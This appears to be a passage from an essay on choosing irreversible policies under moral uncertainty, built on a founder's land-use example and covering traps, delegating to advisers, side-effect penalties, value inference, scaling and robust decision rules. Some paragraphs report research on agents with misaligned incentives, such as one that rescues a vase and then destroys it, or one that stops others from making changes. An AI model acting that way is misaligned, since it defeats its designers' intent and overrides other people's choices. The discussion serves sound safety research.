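The founder would be in this position if A and D were his only policies. A scores 100 by V1 and 0 by V3, while D scores 0 by V1 and 100 by V3. In the full table he also has C, a compromise whose largest proportional regret is 0.6. The three-state case is so severe partly because it has no such compromise. An agent facing an early irreversible move should therefore check whether a compromise is available, since later correction won't help.

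### Traps

In these examples the agent knows where each move leads. Learning theory studies agents that have to find this out, which makes the problem worse. In that field, *regret* usually means the total shortfall over many rounds. Under a low-regret guarantee, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whichever of the possible environments the agent is in.

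Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains why no agent can have such a guarantee when there may be *traps*, states that permanently rule out better outcomes. Suppose action *a* earns 1 every round, while action *b* leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in gets nothing in the second if it starts with *a*, and nothing in the first if it starts with *b*. If it tosses a coin, it loses half the possible reward on average in either environment. Further rounds don't help, because an agent that chose wrongly can't leave the state that earns 0.

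Many theoretical guarantees avoid this by assuming there are no traps or that someone resets the agent from time to time. Others measure regret only from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in a trap counts as a success by this last standard, since all its remaining options are equally bad and it can't choose wrongly. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to satisfy such weaker standards in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they come across, because they have to try everything.

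Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, shows that a cautious agent may never get enough evidence from safe tests. In one example, a controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn. Higher settings earn more, but a worn device has a limited heat margin, and each use takes up some of it in proportion to the square of the setting. The evidence about whether the device is worn also grows with the square of the setting. Collecting evidence therefore uses up the margin, so the total evidence the controller can safely collect is fixed, however long it waits.

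Saligrama defines commitment as the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if the device were worn. The controller can't justify that action by what it learns from taking it. If safe tests can provide at most one nat of information (the unit based on natural logarithms), a controller that must keep the risk of overheating negligible has to give up at least about 18% of the extra reward that a healthy device could earn, and this percentage doesn't fall with time. The result changes when the controller can repeat a safe test indefinitely. In a braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative, so the controller can learn enough to bring its average regret down to zero.

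For the founder, a trial town that uses up untouched land is like the heated device, and a camp that the settlers clear away every autumn is like the brake. The camp is the better experiment if he can learn anything from it about what matters in a town. He might not, since people may value a permanent home for reasons that a summer in a tent can't reveal.

### Asking for help

An adviser who already knows how to avoid the traps can restore the guarantee. In Kosoy's model, the agent may hand any decision to the adviser, then watch what the adviser does and what follows. The adviser must never step into a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability.

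The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. From time to time it picks one at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent lets the adviser decide, and watching what the adviser does helps it rule out hypotheses.

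Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret shrinks and that it needs help less and less often. When the agent's effective horizon is 16 times as long, the upper bound on its average regret halves, while the upper bound on its total requests for help only doubles. The agent can also end up doing much better than its adviser. In an environment without traps, even an adviser who acts at random meets both conditions.

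Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to agents that never meet the same situation twice. Before taking an action, their agent asks a mentor for help if its situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already demonstrated that action. This works only if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) addressed how an agent can avoid irreparable harm, and the later paper proves that the agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.

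The guarantee is weak when situations differ in many respects. If they vary along one dimension, the limit on requests for help grows as the three-quarters power of the number of steps. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 requests in a million steps, and with ten dimensions it is over 500,000. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are.

All this moves the founder's problem to the choice of adviser. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, concedes that the conditions are unrealistic for people, and that they make the model unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes, because the adviser must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. An adviser on values faces a further difficulty, because what counts as a trap depends on the values. A dammed valley is a trap under V3, but under V1 a ban on dams may be the trap,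 so nobody can avoid every trap without deciding whose losses count.

In Kosoy's 2019 theorem, the agent knows what is rewarding and is uncertain only about the facts. Kosoy's earlier result covered the case where only the adviser could see the rewards, but it required a much better adviser, one whose most likely choice was always the best action. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' theorem never sees rewards either, so it could serve a mentor with any values. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, and if the mentor has the wrong values, the agent will have them too.

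### Penalising lost options

An agent without an adviser can still try to avoid losing options. Turner's motivating example is a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers described its task badly. They can correct the description afterwards, but the equipment stays broken. Turner's remedy, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a main goal, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary goals. For each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal afterwards with how well it could pursue that goal after doing nothing for one step.

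penalty = sum, over the auxiliary goals, of the size of the change in what the agent could attain

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one natural choice for the scale, which is the total the agent could attain on the auxiliary goals by doing nothing.

Suppose the founder uses his three candidate values as auxiliary goals. Before he builds anything, he can attain 100 under each. After building a first dam, he could attain 100 under V1, 90 under V2 and 20 under V3. The losses total 10 + 80 = 90, and dividing by 300 gives a penalty of 0.3. If the dam brings an immediate benefit of 5, he should build it when λ is 10, because the adjusted reward is 5 − 10 × 0.3 = 2, but not when λ is 20, because the adjusted reward is then −1.

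A penalty that compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) considers an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise break. The agent incurs the penalty for as long as the vase is intact, so it may collect its reward and then get rid of the vase. Comparing each act with doing nothing for one step removes this incentive, because the agent incurs a penalty for the rescue only once.

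Turner tested the method in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents had to complete a task without causing damage that the main goal didn't cover. Even when Turner generated the auxiliary goals at random, so they carried no information about the right goal, the agents completed their tasks and kept their options open. The method also worked in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, without making the agents worse at their tasks.

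These results suggest that acts that ruin one goal often ruin many others, so even arbitrary goals can stand in for an unknown one. This is encouraging for the founder, but the evidence comes from simple simulated worlds, and his three values compete for the same land. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ and no formal guarantee about how often an agent will break a safety limit.

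Turner proves that if scores run from 0 to 1 and the designer draws 200 random goals independently, the average change across the sample will be within 0.1 of the true average over all such goals with a probability of at least 96%. So a modest sample is enough to estimate how much an act changes the prospects of a typical goal, though the right goal may not be typical.

### Whether keeping options open is neutral

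Policy D leaves nearly everything untouched, but it does not keep the most options open. Under D, the land stays as it is for good, so signing it rules out the towns that V1 wants and the universities that V2 wants. Of the 300 points available, D puts 200 out of reach, slightly more than the 190 lost under A, which builds for comfort. B puts 150 out of reach and C 130.

The count treats the three values as equally important. If the founder weights the lost points by his credences instead, A removes 37, C removes 39, B removes 55 and D removes 90. Each figure is 100 minus the policy's average score, so A ranks first again. He can't measure how open a policy is without first deciding how much each value counts, which he had hoped to avoid.

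Waiting can also remove options. The long delay considered earlier removes 60 points by V1 and 10 by V2, a total close to the dam's 90. Weighted by credence, the delay removes 39 points and the dam only 11. Yet attainable utility preservation gives waiting no penalty, because it measures every act against doing nothing. An agent that follows it may therefore be indifferent to damage it allows, even if it takes great care not to cause any.

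The penalty also applies to gains, so if a new school made V2 easier to satisfy, the founder would incur the same penalty as for an equal loss. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* contrasts this with the method in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which penalises only losses. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the penalty counts only the agent's own options, so a founder could keep every possibility open for himself while the settlers lost theirs.

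An agent that values open options may stop other people from using them. Krakovna and colleagues showed that penalising irreversible changes can give an agent a reason to prevent others from making them. A trustee with this motive would stop a family from building a house in order to keep the plot empty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found the same problem when they rewarded an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. They addressed it by excluding any task that would have become impossible anyway under a default course of action, such as doing nothing. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when every action has only one possible outcome. In gridworld tests, it also prevented side effects better than penalising irreversible actions did.

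With this remedy, whatever would happen by default no longer counts as a loss, so the choice of default determines what the trustee tries to prevent. The trustee has no reason to protect the land from the settlers if the default is that they build as they please, but every house counts as a loss if the default is an empty valley.

Keeping options open is still useful when the candidate values have similar requirements. The founder's water rights helped V2 and took only 5 points from the others, and a flood that poisoned the valley would be bad under all three values. But preserving an option that matters to only one value means giving something up. And if that value isn't on the founder's list, he can destroy the option and none of these measures will show a loss.

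## Listing the candidate values and allowing for those left out

The founder chose his three candidate values, their credences and the range scale himself, and different choices could change which policy ranks highest. He must also decide how much to allow for values he hasn't thought of.

### What the uncertainty is about

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe a government that knows everything a carbon tax would do but doesn't know how to weigh future people against present ones. A moral realist, who believes such questions have answers whatever anyone thinks, can treat this uncertainty much like uncertainty about the weather.

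Someone who doesn't believe in such answers can still be mistaken about his values. He may care about comfort only because he has never pictured a comfortable town where everyone is bored. On a popular view, what matters is a person's *idealised values*, those they would hold after reflecting with all the relevant information, plenty of time and no errors of reasoning.

It is hard to say which kind of reflection is ideal. Two people who know all the same facts can still disagree about whether to give up a strong intuition for a simple principle. The founder could use his present opinions to pick the procedure, but he may be as torn about procedures as he is about V1 and V2. Or he could pick the procedure he would endorse after ideal reflection, but this is circular and excludes almost nothing, since even a man brainwashed into caring only about untouched land will be glad of the brainwashing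 afterwards.

Different procedures may also lead to different values. Suppose the founder could either study alone for a thousand years or spend the time arguing in a council of people from many cultures. He expects solitary study to lead him to V1 with probability 0.8 and V2 with probability 0.2. For the council, he puts the probabilities at 0.4 for V1, 0.4 for V2 and 0.2 for V3. If he gives the two procedures equal weight, he gets his original credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

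Those credences don't show how much the results differ between the procedures. If only solitary study counts, policy A averages 82 and C, the joint design, averages 62. If only the council counts, A averages 44 and C averages 60. If there is no fact about which procedure is correct, the equal weights are the founder's decision about how much authority each procedure should have, not probabilities.

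He might hope that all sensible procedures would eventually lead to the same answer. Even if they don't, they may rule out the same actions, since it's hard to imagine one that would lead him to poison the valley. How much he should rely on this hope depends on how firm his values already are. If he has no settled view, he loses little by acting as though reflection has a single endpoint, because he has no conviction to give up. Someone who already cares deeply about untouched land would be risking that conviction on a procedure whose result may be partly arbitrary.

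### Inferring values from behaviour

The founder may distrust his own account of what he values and look at how he has lived instead. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that he can't infer his values from his behaviour without further assumptions. The paper describes a person as a combination of a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a planner, which turns those scores into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function given a suitable planner, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

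Say the founder has spent his life building comfortable towns. He may value comfort and be good at pursuing it. He may hate comfort and always do what he likes least. Or he may value nothing and build towns out of habit. All three explanations fit everything he has done. Watching him longer wouldn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything he does.

Preferring the simplest explanation would probably favour the explanation from habit over a realistic one. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanation from habit comes close to this limit, because it consists of the behaviour plus a short statement that nothing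 matters to him. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it includes genuine aims and a long list of human biases.

The perverse explanation also does well on simplicity. We can build it from any realistic explanation by negating all the scores and having the planner treat low scores as high ones. The behaviour stays the same and the program is only a few symbols longer, so a preference for simplicity can't reliably distinguish the founder's values from their exact opposite.

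The argument has a loophole because the length of a program depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. The paper limits its argument to "reasonable" languages, but what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. Still, nobody could design a language to favour the true explanation without already knowing it.

People infer each other's values, so they must be adding assumptions to what they observe. They might assume that others are fairly competent at getting what they want, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. The paper calls these normative assumptions and argues that people must share them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The founder can use them too, as long as he remembers that his list then depends on them. Even his saying "I value comfort" is evidence of his values only if someone assumes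 that he means it.

### Choosing a scale

Some values neither score actions nor rank them by how well they comply. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the Ten Commandments as an example. Other values rank options but don't score them. For these, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule, a voting method in which each option gets one point for every option ranked below it. When these points are weighted by the founder's credences, A gets 2.1 and C, which comes second under all three values, gets 2.0.

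When values do provide scores, using only the rankings discards information. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories have equal credence, and three options score 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. The Borda rule produces a three-way tie. On the range scale, where each theory's scores run from 0 to 100, the middle option scores 90 on both theories, while the other two average 50. With the original numbers, the last option beats the middle one by an average of 50 to 49.5, but only because the second theory happens to use bigger numbers.

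Two theories can share a judgement that doesn't give a single exchange rate between their units of value. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, and prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. Both hold that saving two people in the same situation is twice as good as saving one, so one could try to use the value of saving one person as a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues test this with a drug that gives people nine more years of life, and a form of prioritarianism that takes the square root of each person's total years. One prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones if the people have lived 16 years, and nearly twice as many if they have lived 64.

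Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, is more hopeful, arguing that the content of moral theories, including the reasons behind their judgements, can show how to compare them. This seems promising when two theories differ only in how much weight they give to animals, because human wellbeing can then serve as the unit. It is harder to see what V1 and V3 have in common.

If the values don't supply a unit, the founder has to impose one. MacAskill and colleagues think a good scale should give every theory "equal say", and argue that only equal variance does so, under either of two precise definitions of the idea. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it takes every policy into account, whereas the range depends only on the best and the worst. For example, one value might give 100 to one of ten policies and 0 to the rest, while another gives 100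 to five and 0 to the other five. Both have the same range, but the first distinguishes between only 9 of the 45 pairs of policies and the second between 25, so the second will usually have more influence. Equalising the variance reduces that influence.

It makes little difference in the founder's table. If V1 keeps its scores, V2's shrink by about 8% and V3's grow by about 6%. A then averages 62.8 and C 59.6. But the variance also depends on how many policies he lists. If he replaces A with four nearly identical town plans, C overtakes all of them, even though they offer nothing new. The range scale doesn't have this problem, but it is sensitive to the extremes, which is why the surveyor's report that D was never feasible eliminated A's lead.

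Neither scale allows more to be at stake under one value than under another. Makins describes a lottery winner who is deciding whether to give the money to an effective charity or to family. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. Weighted by credence, the charity averages 424 and the family 40. On the range scale the family would win by 60 to 40, because the 990-point difference in the first theory would count for no more than the 20-point difference in the second. Makins counts sensitivity to stakes as an advantage, and compares it to wearing a seatbelt despite probably not crashing.

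The founder faces the same choice if V3 holds that losing untouched land is far more serious than anything V1 and V2 care about.

| Stakes claimed by V3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 63 | 45 | 61 | 10 |
| Twice as large | 63 | 48 | 65 | 20 |
| Ten times as large | 63 | 72 | 97 | 100 |

With the founder's credence in V3 held at 0.1, C overtakes A once V3's stakes are more than 1.5 times as large, and D overtakes C at 9.5 times. So he can't say that A is best on average until he has chosen a scale, which his credences don't determine.

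### Swamping

Suppose the founder has a credence of one in a million in a fourth value, V4. According to V4, the land is sacred, and D is better than every other policy by 100 million points. This raises D's average from 10 to 110. He would then sign D because of a value he is almost certain is wrong.

Makins calls this *swamping* and points out that it is the bad side of sensitivity to stakes. Infinite stakes are a separate problem. If one value makes a policy infinitely good and another makes it infinitely bad, the policy's average is undefined and the method gives no answer. With V4 the average is defined, but few people would accept the resulting answer.

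One reason to keep V4 on the list is the principle that a rational person gives some credence to every claim that isn't logically impossible, even the claim that torturing babies for fun is obligatory. Tarsney is sympathetic to this principle but adds that such a credence can be too small to matter in practice. That is true if the stakes have a limit. If they don't, someone can always describe a value whose stakes are large enough to make up for its tiny credence.

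The range scale and the variance scale both prevent swamping by ignoring all claims about stakes, including any that deserve attention. On the range scale, V4 can move an average by at most 0.0001 points. The founder could instead follow only the most probable value, but then he would sign A and disregard 40% of his credence. Or he could ignore any value with a credence below some limit, such as one in a thousand. The result would then depend on how he divides up the list, because a value with a credence of 1% would disappear if he entered it as twenty slightly different versions.

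Makins proposes that the agent ask how much they would desire an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives the option. The answers have a common unit because they are all strengths of the same person's desires. Makins argues that this approach also accommodates theories that don't assign scores, such as the Ten Commandments, and prevents swamping. If V4 were true, the founder might want to protect the land twice as much as he now wants anything else, but probably not a million times as much.

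This is the most appealing remedy for someone making a personal choice, but it suits the founder less well. Makins intends the desires to include self-interest, balanced against moral commitment, whereas the founder is signing on behalf of people who will live long after him. The remedy also lets his present desires determine how much each value matters, when he would rather have left that to reflection. If he would care little about the land even if V3 were true, V3 will have little influence on the deed.

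### Values nobody has thought of

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) use *unawareness* to mean failing to consider or conceive of some state, act or outcome that matters to a decision. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's book *Beyond Uncertainty* is about reasoning with unknown possibilities. The founder may likewise be unaware of some values.

History suggests that he is. Tarsney notes that many societies accepted slavery and the abandonment of infants, and expects our descendants to find some of our moral beliefs absurd, in ways that even the most thoughtful people today couldn't guess. People also tend to be overconfident. When researchers ask them for a range that is 90% likely to contain some date or quantity, the right answer falls outside it much more than 10% of the time. Nobody can run that test on moral beliefs, but there is little reason to expect people to do better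 on them.

The founder can add a *catch-all* entry to his list, meaning "some value I haven't thought of". If he gives it a credence of 10% and reduces the others in proportion, the listed values contribute 56.7 points to A, 54.9 to C and 9 to D. He doesn't know how the policies would score on the missing value, but on the range scale it can add at most 10 points to any of them. A therefore still beats D whatever the missing value is, but C beats A if it scores more than 18 points higher than A on that value.

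He can also ask how large the catch-all could be before a comparison becomes uncertain. The limit is about 2% for A against C and about 35% for A against D. These limits also depend on the scale. If the missing value could have ten times the usual stakes, A's lead over D would be safe only with a catch-all of up to about 5%.

Sometimes an agent notices a missing value before it has to fix its policy. Shortly before signing, the founder might realise that the suffering of wild animals could matter in itself. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a rule for growing awareness called *reverse Bayesianism*, which keeps the old credences in the same ratio. If the new value gets 10%, the others fall from 60%, 30% and 10% to 54%, 27% and 9%.

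The rule is reasonable when the discovery has no bearing on the old values, but it often has one. The founder may realise that he cared about animals all along when he thought he cared about untouched land. The new value should then take its whole 10% from V3. Under the rule, C overtakes A if the new value scores it more than 18 points higher. If the 10% comes from V3 alone, the difference has to exceed 60 points. The right update depends on what he has learned about his reasons for holding V3, so he can't determine it from a rule about ratios alone.

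### Whether far-reaching policies can be ranked

The catch-all calculation assumed that the founder could put a number on his unawareness. Perhaps he can't, because any number would be arbitrary. His evaluation of each policy would then be a range, with no grounds for picking one number within it. If the ranges for A and C overlap, A may be neither better than C, nor worse, nor equally good.

A small improvement shows how this differs from a tie. Suppose adding a footbridge would make C slightly better by every value. If A and C were tied, the footbridge would make C the better choice. But if the founder has no idea how to weigh the considerations on each side, the footbridge won't change that.

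Some argue that everyone who tries to benefit the world as a whole, for all time, is in this position. A man who mends his roof is also unaware of some of the consequences, but he understands how roofs work, and people have been mending them successfully for thousands of years. The effects of a permanent deed depend on institutions, technologies and beliefs that don't exist yet, and the record of such attempts is poor. A medieval benefactor who wanted to help distant generations might well have paid for forced conversions, and probably wouldn't have thought of paying for scientific experiments. If unnoticed considerations can turn a policy from good to bad, and nobody can say how likely this is, then the ranges for all the policies may overlap. In that case, impartial concern for the future would give the founder no reason to prefer any of them.

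One reply is that this proves too much, since the man on the roof can't measure his unawareness either. Whatever he is unaware of lies outside his picture of the situation. He relies on experience with other roofs, none exactly like this one. The founder can likewise rely on experience with other settlements, though it is weaker evidence.

People can also have good reasons for a judgement without being able to state them. Mathematicians often sense correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and skilled forecasters predict political events better than chance without listing everything that might happen. Those who make this reply see the near and distant future as a continuum, with no point at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

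A third reply is that unknown effects cancel out. If the founder has no more reason to think they favour A than C, he can treat them as equal on average and decide by what he does know. But this assumes the point in dispute, because treating the unknown effects as balanced requires a precise judgement about them, and the argument was that he isn't entitled to one.

The comparison with the roof is harder to answer, but a difference of degree can be enough. As the catch-all showed, a little unawareness leaves A and C unranked, while it takes a great deal to bring D level with A. The sceptical argument works only if unknown considerations could outweigh everything on the founder's list. That seems far-fetched for a deed that lasts ten years but not for one that lasts for ever, and a record of forecasting events a few years ahead is little evidence either way. Even if the sceptics are right,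 the founder still has to sign something, and their argument doesn't help him choose what to sign.

### Looking for a policy that is good enough

Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision-making* for problems in which nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. They simulate each policy in a large number of possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* illustrates the method with flood walls. After a first round of analysis, the planners may find a design that nobody had considered, or see that they need to examine some futures more closely. They then repeat the analysis.

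In a 2000 study described by Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert used this method to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of both. They ran the policies under 1,611 sets of assumptions and measured the regret of each. They found that the combination can do better than the tax alone if people's preferences vary and either the new technologies bring better returns as they spread or people learn about them through use. The last step in such an analysis is to search for futures in which the recommended policy would fail.

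Much of the benefit to the founder comes from the search. A founder who has only A and B in mind might well invent C by studying where each fails. This reduces his unawareness, though he can't know by how much.

The method often comes with a decision rule called *robust satisficing*. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the rule for uncertainty about facts and set aside uncertainty about values, but the founder can apply it to both.

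Suppose the founder can say only that his credence in V1 is between 0.4 and 0.8, with the rest divided three to one between V2 and V3. Over this range, C averages between 60.5 and 61.5, while A averages between 44.5 and 81.5. If an average of 60 is good enough, he should choose C, because C always reaches that and A does so only if his credence in V1 is at least 0.57.

He might instead choose the policy that is best over the largest part of the range, which would be A, at about 55%. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this rule to an election in which each voter names one candidate and similar candidates split the vote. If the founder's lawyers drafted two slightly different versions of A, each might be best over about 28% of the range, and C would win with 45%. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so both versions of A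 would keep all their votes.

This protection requires a fixed standard of what is good enough. Analysts who use robust decision-making usually define the standard by regret, so adding or removing an option changes it. The range scale has the same fault, since ruling out D raises C's score under V3 even though C would save no more trees than before. The founder would do better to state each standard in the value's own terms, such as the share of the valley that must stay wild.

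The method gives no way to choose the standard, and the choice can decide the result. If the founder requires 65 instead of 60, C fails everywhere and A meets the standard in about 45% of the range.

Mogensen and Thorstad also worry that the rule relies on the probabilities it was meant to avoid. To say that C passes in more of the range than A, the founder needs some way to measure parts of the range. If he treats every point in it as equally likely, his average credences are 0.6 in V1, 0.3 in V2 and 0.1 in V3. These are the credences he started with, and they put A ahead. One answer is that the measure isn't a probability, because no point in the range is the uniquely correct credence. Mogensen and Thorstad find this less convincing when the rule counts possible futures directly, since exactly one of those will happen.

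The founder could count his candidate values in the same way. Policy C scores at least 40 by all three values, and every other policy scores that high by at most one. A moral realist should hesitate to treat this count as free of probabilities, because he thinks exactly one value is right, and counting the values equally looks like giving them equal credence. Someone who thinks that reflection has no single endpoint can more easily defend treating the count that way.

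Nor do the methods have a long-run record of success, because they are recent. Some people hope that a policy that is acceptable in many known circumstances is also more likely to avoid disaster in unknown ones. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this idea but aren't sure they would endorse it. It could fail badly if a missing value counted against something that all the policies have in common. For example, perhaps it is wrong to impose permanent rules on people who never agreed to them. In that case A, B, C and D are all bad, and comparing them with each other would not show it.

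## What agreement and averaging guarantee

The strongest guarantee a policy can have is that it is the best one available by every candidate value. Someone with such a policy could choose it without credences or a common scale. The founder has no such policy, because a different policy is best by each of his three values. He can still use agreement among his values to rule out bad policies.

One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every candidate value and higher on at least one. For example, C dominates the even mixture of A and B.

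None of the four original policies dominates another. A, B and D are each the sole best by one value. C comes second by all three, and any policy that beats it by one value loses to it by the other two. Agreement among the values therefore rules out the mixture but doesn't determine which of the four policies the founder should sign.

The case against the mixture also depends on which values he lists. If he added a fourth value that favoured variety, a valley divided between two kinds of town might score higher than C by that value, and C would no longer dominate it. Adding values to the list makes any remaining agreement more trustworthy, but usually reduces how much agreement there is.

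### Preferences with gaps

A founder who prefers C to the mixture but has no view on how A compares with C has an incomplete preference. Standard expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because its completeness axiom requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Aumann (1962) developed a version without this axiom in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

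Aumann's approach finds a single utility function that respects every preference the agent has. An agent who maximises it never picks an option when he prefers another available one. But Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that such a function ranks all the options, so it doesn't show which comparisons the agent had left open. For example, the founder's credence-weighted average correctly puts C above the mixture, but it also puts A above C, a comparison the founder had left open.

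Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, keep the gaps by using a set of utility functions instead of one:

P is at least as good as Q if and only if P's expected utility is at least as high as Q's by every function in the set

They prove that a preference over lotteries takes this form whenever it satisfies the other standard axioms, and that the set is unique in a well-defined sense. Evren compares such an agent to a coalition that acts only on what all its members accept. If the founder's set consists of V1, V2 and V3, he prefers C to the mixture and has no preference between A and C. The theorem shows that he can be undecided and still consistent, but he still has to sign something.

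### Choosing while values still conflict

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1986) argues that agents often have to act before they have balanced their values, and that a rational act then needs only to be "admissible", not optimal. The agents may have run out of time, or there may be no correct exchange rate between their values.

*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi, 2006) illustrates the idea with two leaders who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George wants to stay the course, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. Levi treats George's evaluation, Tony's, and every weighted average of the two as permissible. An option is admissible if at least one permissible evaluation ranks it first.

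The phased withdrawal is admissible only if it is a good enough compromise. Suppose each leader scores his favourite option 1 and the other's favourite 0. If both give the withdrawal 0.4, it averages 0.4 whatever the weights, while one of the other options always averages at least 0.5. Levi calls the withdrawal "second worst" in this case and rules it out. If both give it 0.6, it comes first when the two leaders count equally, so it is admissible. When their scores for it differ, it is admissible exactly when the two scores add up to at least 1.

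If the founder allows every possible weighting, all four policies are admissible. A, B and D come first when all the weight is on V1, V2 or V3 respectively. C comes first with equal weights, averaging 56.7 against 50 for B, 36.7 for A and 33.3 for D. He can narrow the choice by ruling out some weightings. If he is sure that V1 deserves between 0.4 and 0.8 of the weight, and he divides the rest three to one between V2 and V3, only A and C remain admissible.

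Levi then has the agent apply *second-order values*, which are standards for choosing among admissible options, until one option is left or the standards run out. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) describes one that Levi uses, security. A founder who judged security by each policy's lowest score would sign C, whose lowest score is 40, but he would sign A if his first standard were to follow the most likely value. The order of the standards can therefore decide the result, and he may be as unsure about the order as he was about the values.

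Under Levi's rule, whether an option is admissible can depend on what else is available. In the example where both leaders give the phased withdrawal 0.4, it is admissible if the only alternative is to stay the course, but not if leaving at once is also an option. Many economists consider this inconsistent. Levi accepts it because comparing options two at a time can miss that, under every weighting, at least one of the two extremes beats the compromise.

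A more lenient rule, which Levi attributes to Amartya Sen and Peter Walley, rejects an option only if some single alternative beats it by every permissible evaluation. This rule would keep the phased withdrawal even at 0.4. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the two rules usually agree once the agent can also randomize between options. A coin toss between staying and leaving has an expected score of 0.5 by both evaluations, so the lenient rule would then also reject a phased withdrawal that scores 0.4.

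This is a good argument if each side's prospects before the toss are what matter. Afterwards, one side has 1 and the other has 0, whereas the phased withdrawal would have given each 0.4. A founder who objects to a score of 0 by any candidate value may prefer the certain compromise, even though the toss has a higher expected score by every value.

### Why undominated policies maximise a weighted sum

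When mixtures are available, every undominated policy has the highest weighted sum of scores under some set of weights. The proof is easiest to picture with two values, V1 and V2. Each policy is then a point on a graph, with its V1 score on the horizontal axis and its V2 score on the vertical axis. The mixtures of two policies lie on the straight line between their points, so the points the founder can reach form a convex region.

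Now take an undominated policy P. Everything better than P by both values lies above and to the right of it, in a quadrant that the region never enters. A straight line can always separate two such areas, and this one has to pass through P. It can't slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant. The line therefore has an equation of this form, in which neither weight is negative:

w1 × (score by V1) + w2 × (score by V2) = P's weighted sum

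Every policy the founder can reach lies on the line or on the side away from the quadrant, so none has a higher weighted sum than P. With three values, a plane replaces the line. Schervish and colleagues prove a closely related result for uncertainty about facts. If an option isn't best under any permissible set of probabilities, some mixture of options that are each best under at least one permissible set has a higher expected score than that option under every permissible set.

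Conversely, a policy with the highest weighted sum is always undominated if every weight is positive, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This can fail if a weight is zero. A founder who counted only V1 might be indifferent between two equally comfortable town plans, even if one of them needlessly destroyed a meadow.

So a founder who signs an undominated policy acts as if he had weighed his values, but different policies may need different weights. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under stronger assumptions, a single set of weights accounts for an agent's whole ranking. Harsanyi was combining different people's preferences, but the theorem also applies to candidate values. It assumes that each value ranks lotteries by expected score, that the founder's overall ranking also satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and that he is indifferent between any two options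 that score the same on every value. The founder's overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the scores, plus a constant.

The proof starts from the last assumption, which makes the founder's overall utility depend only on an option's three scores. Under the axioms, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible results, and each of its three scores is an average in the same way. The function that turns scores into overall utility must therefore preserve averages, and the only functions that do are weighted sums plus a constant.

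Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also assumes that the founder can already rank every pair of options, which he has been unable to do. It gives him a reason to look for weights only if he thinks he ought to have a complete ranking.

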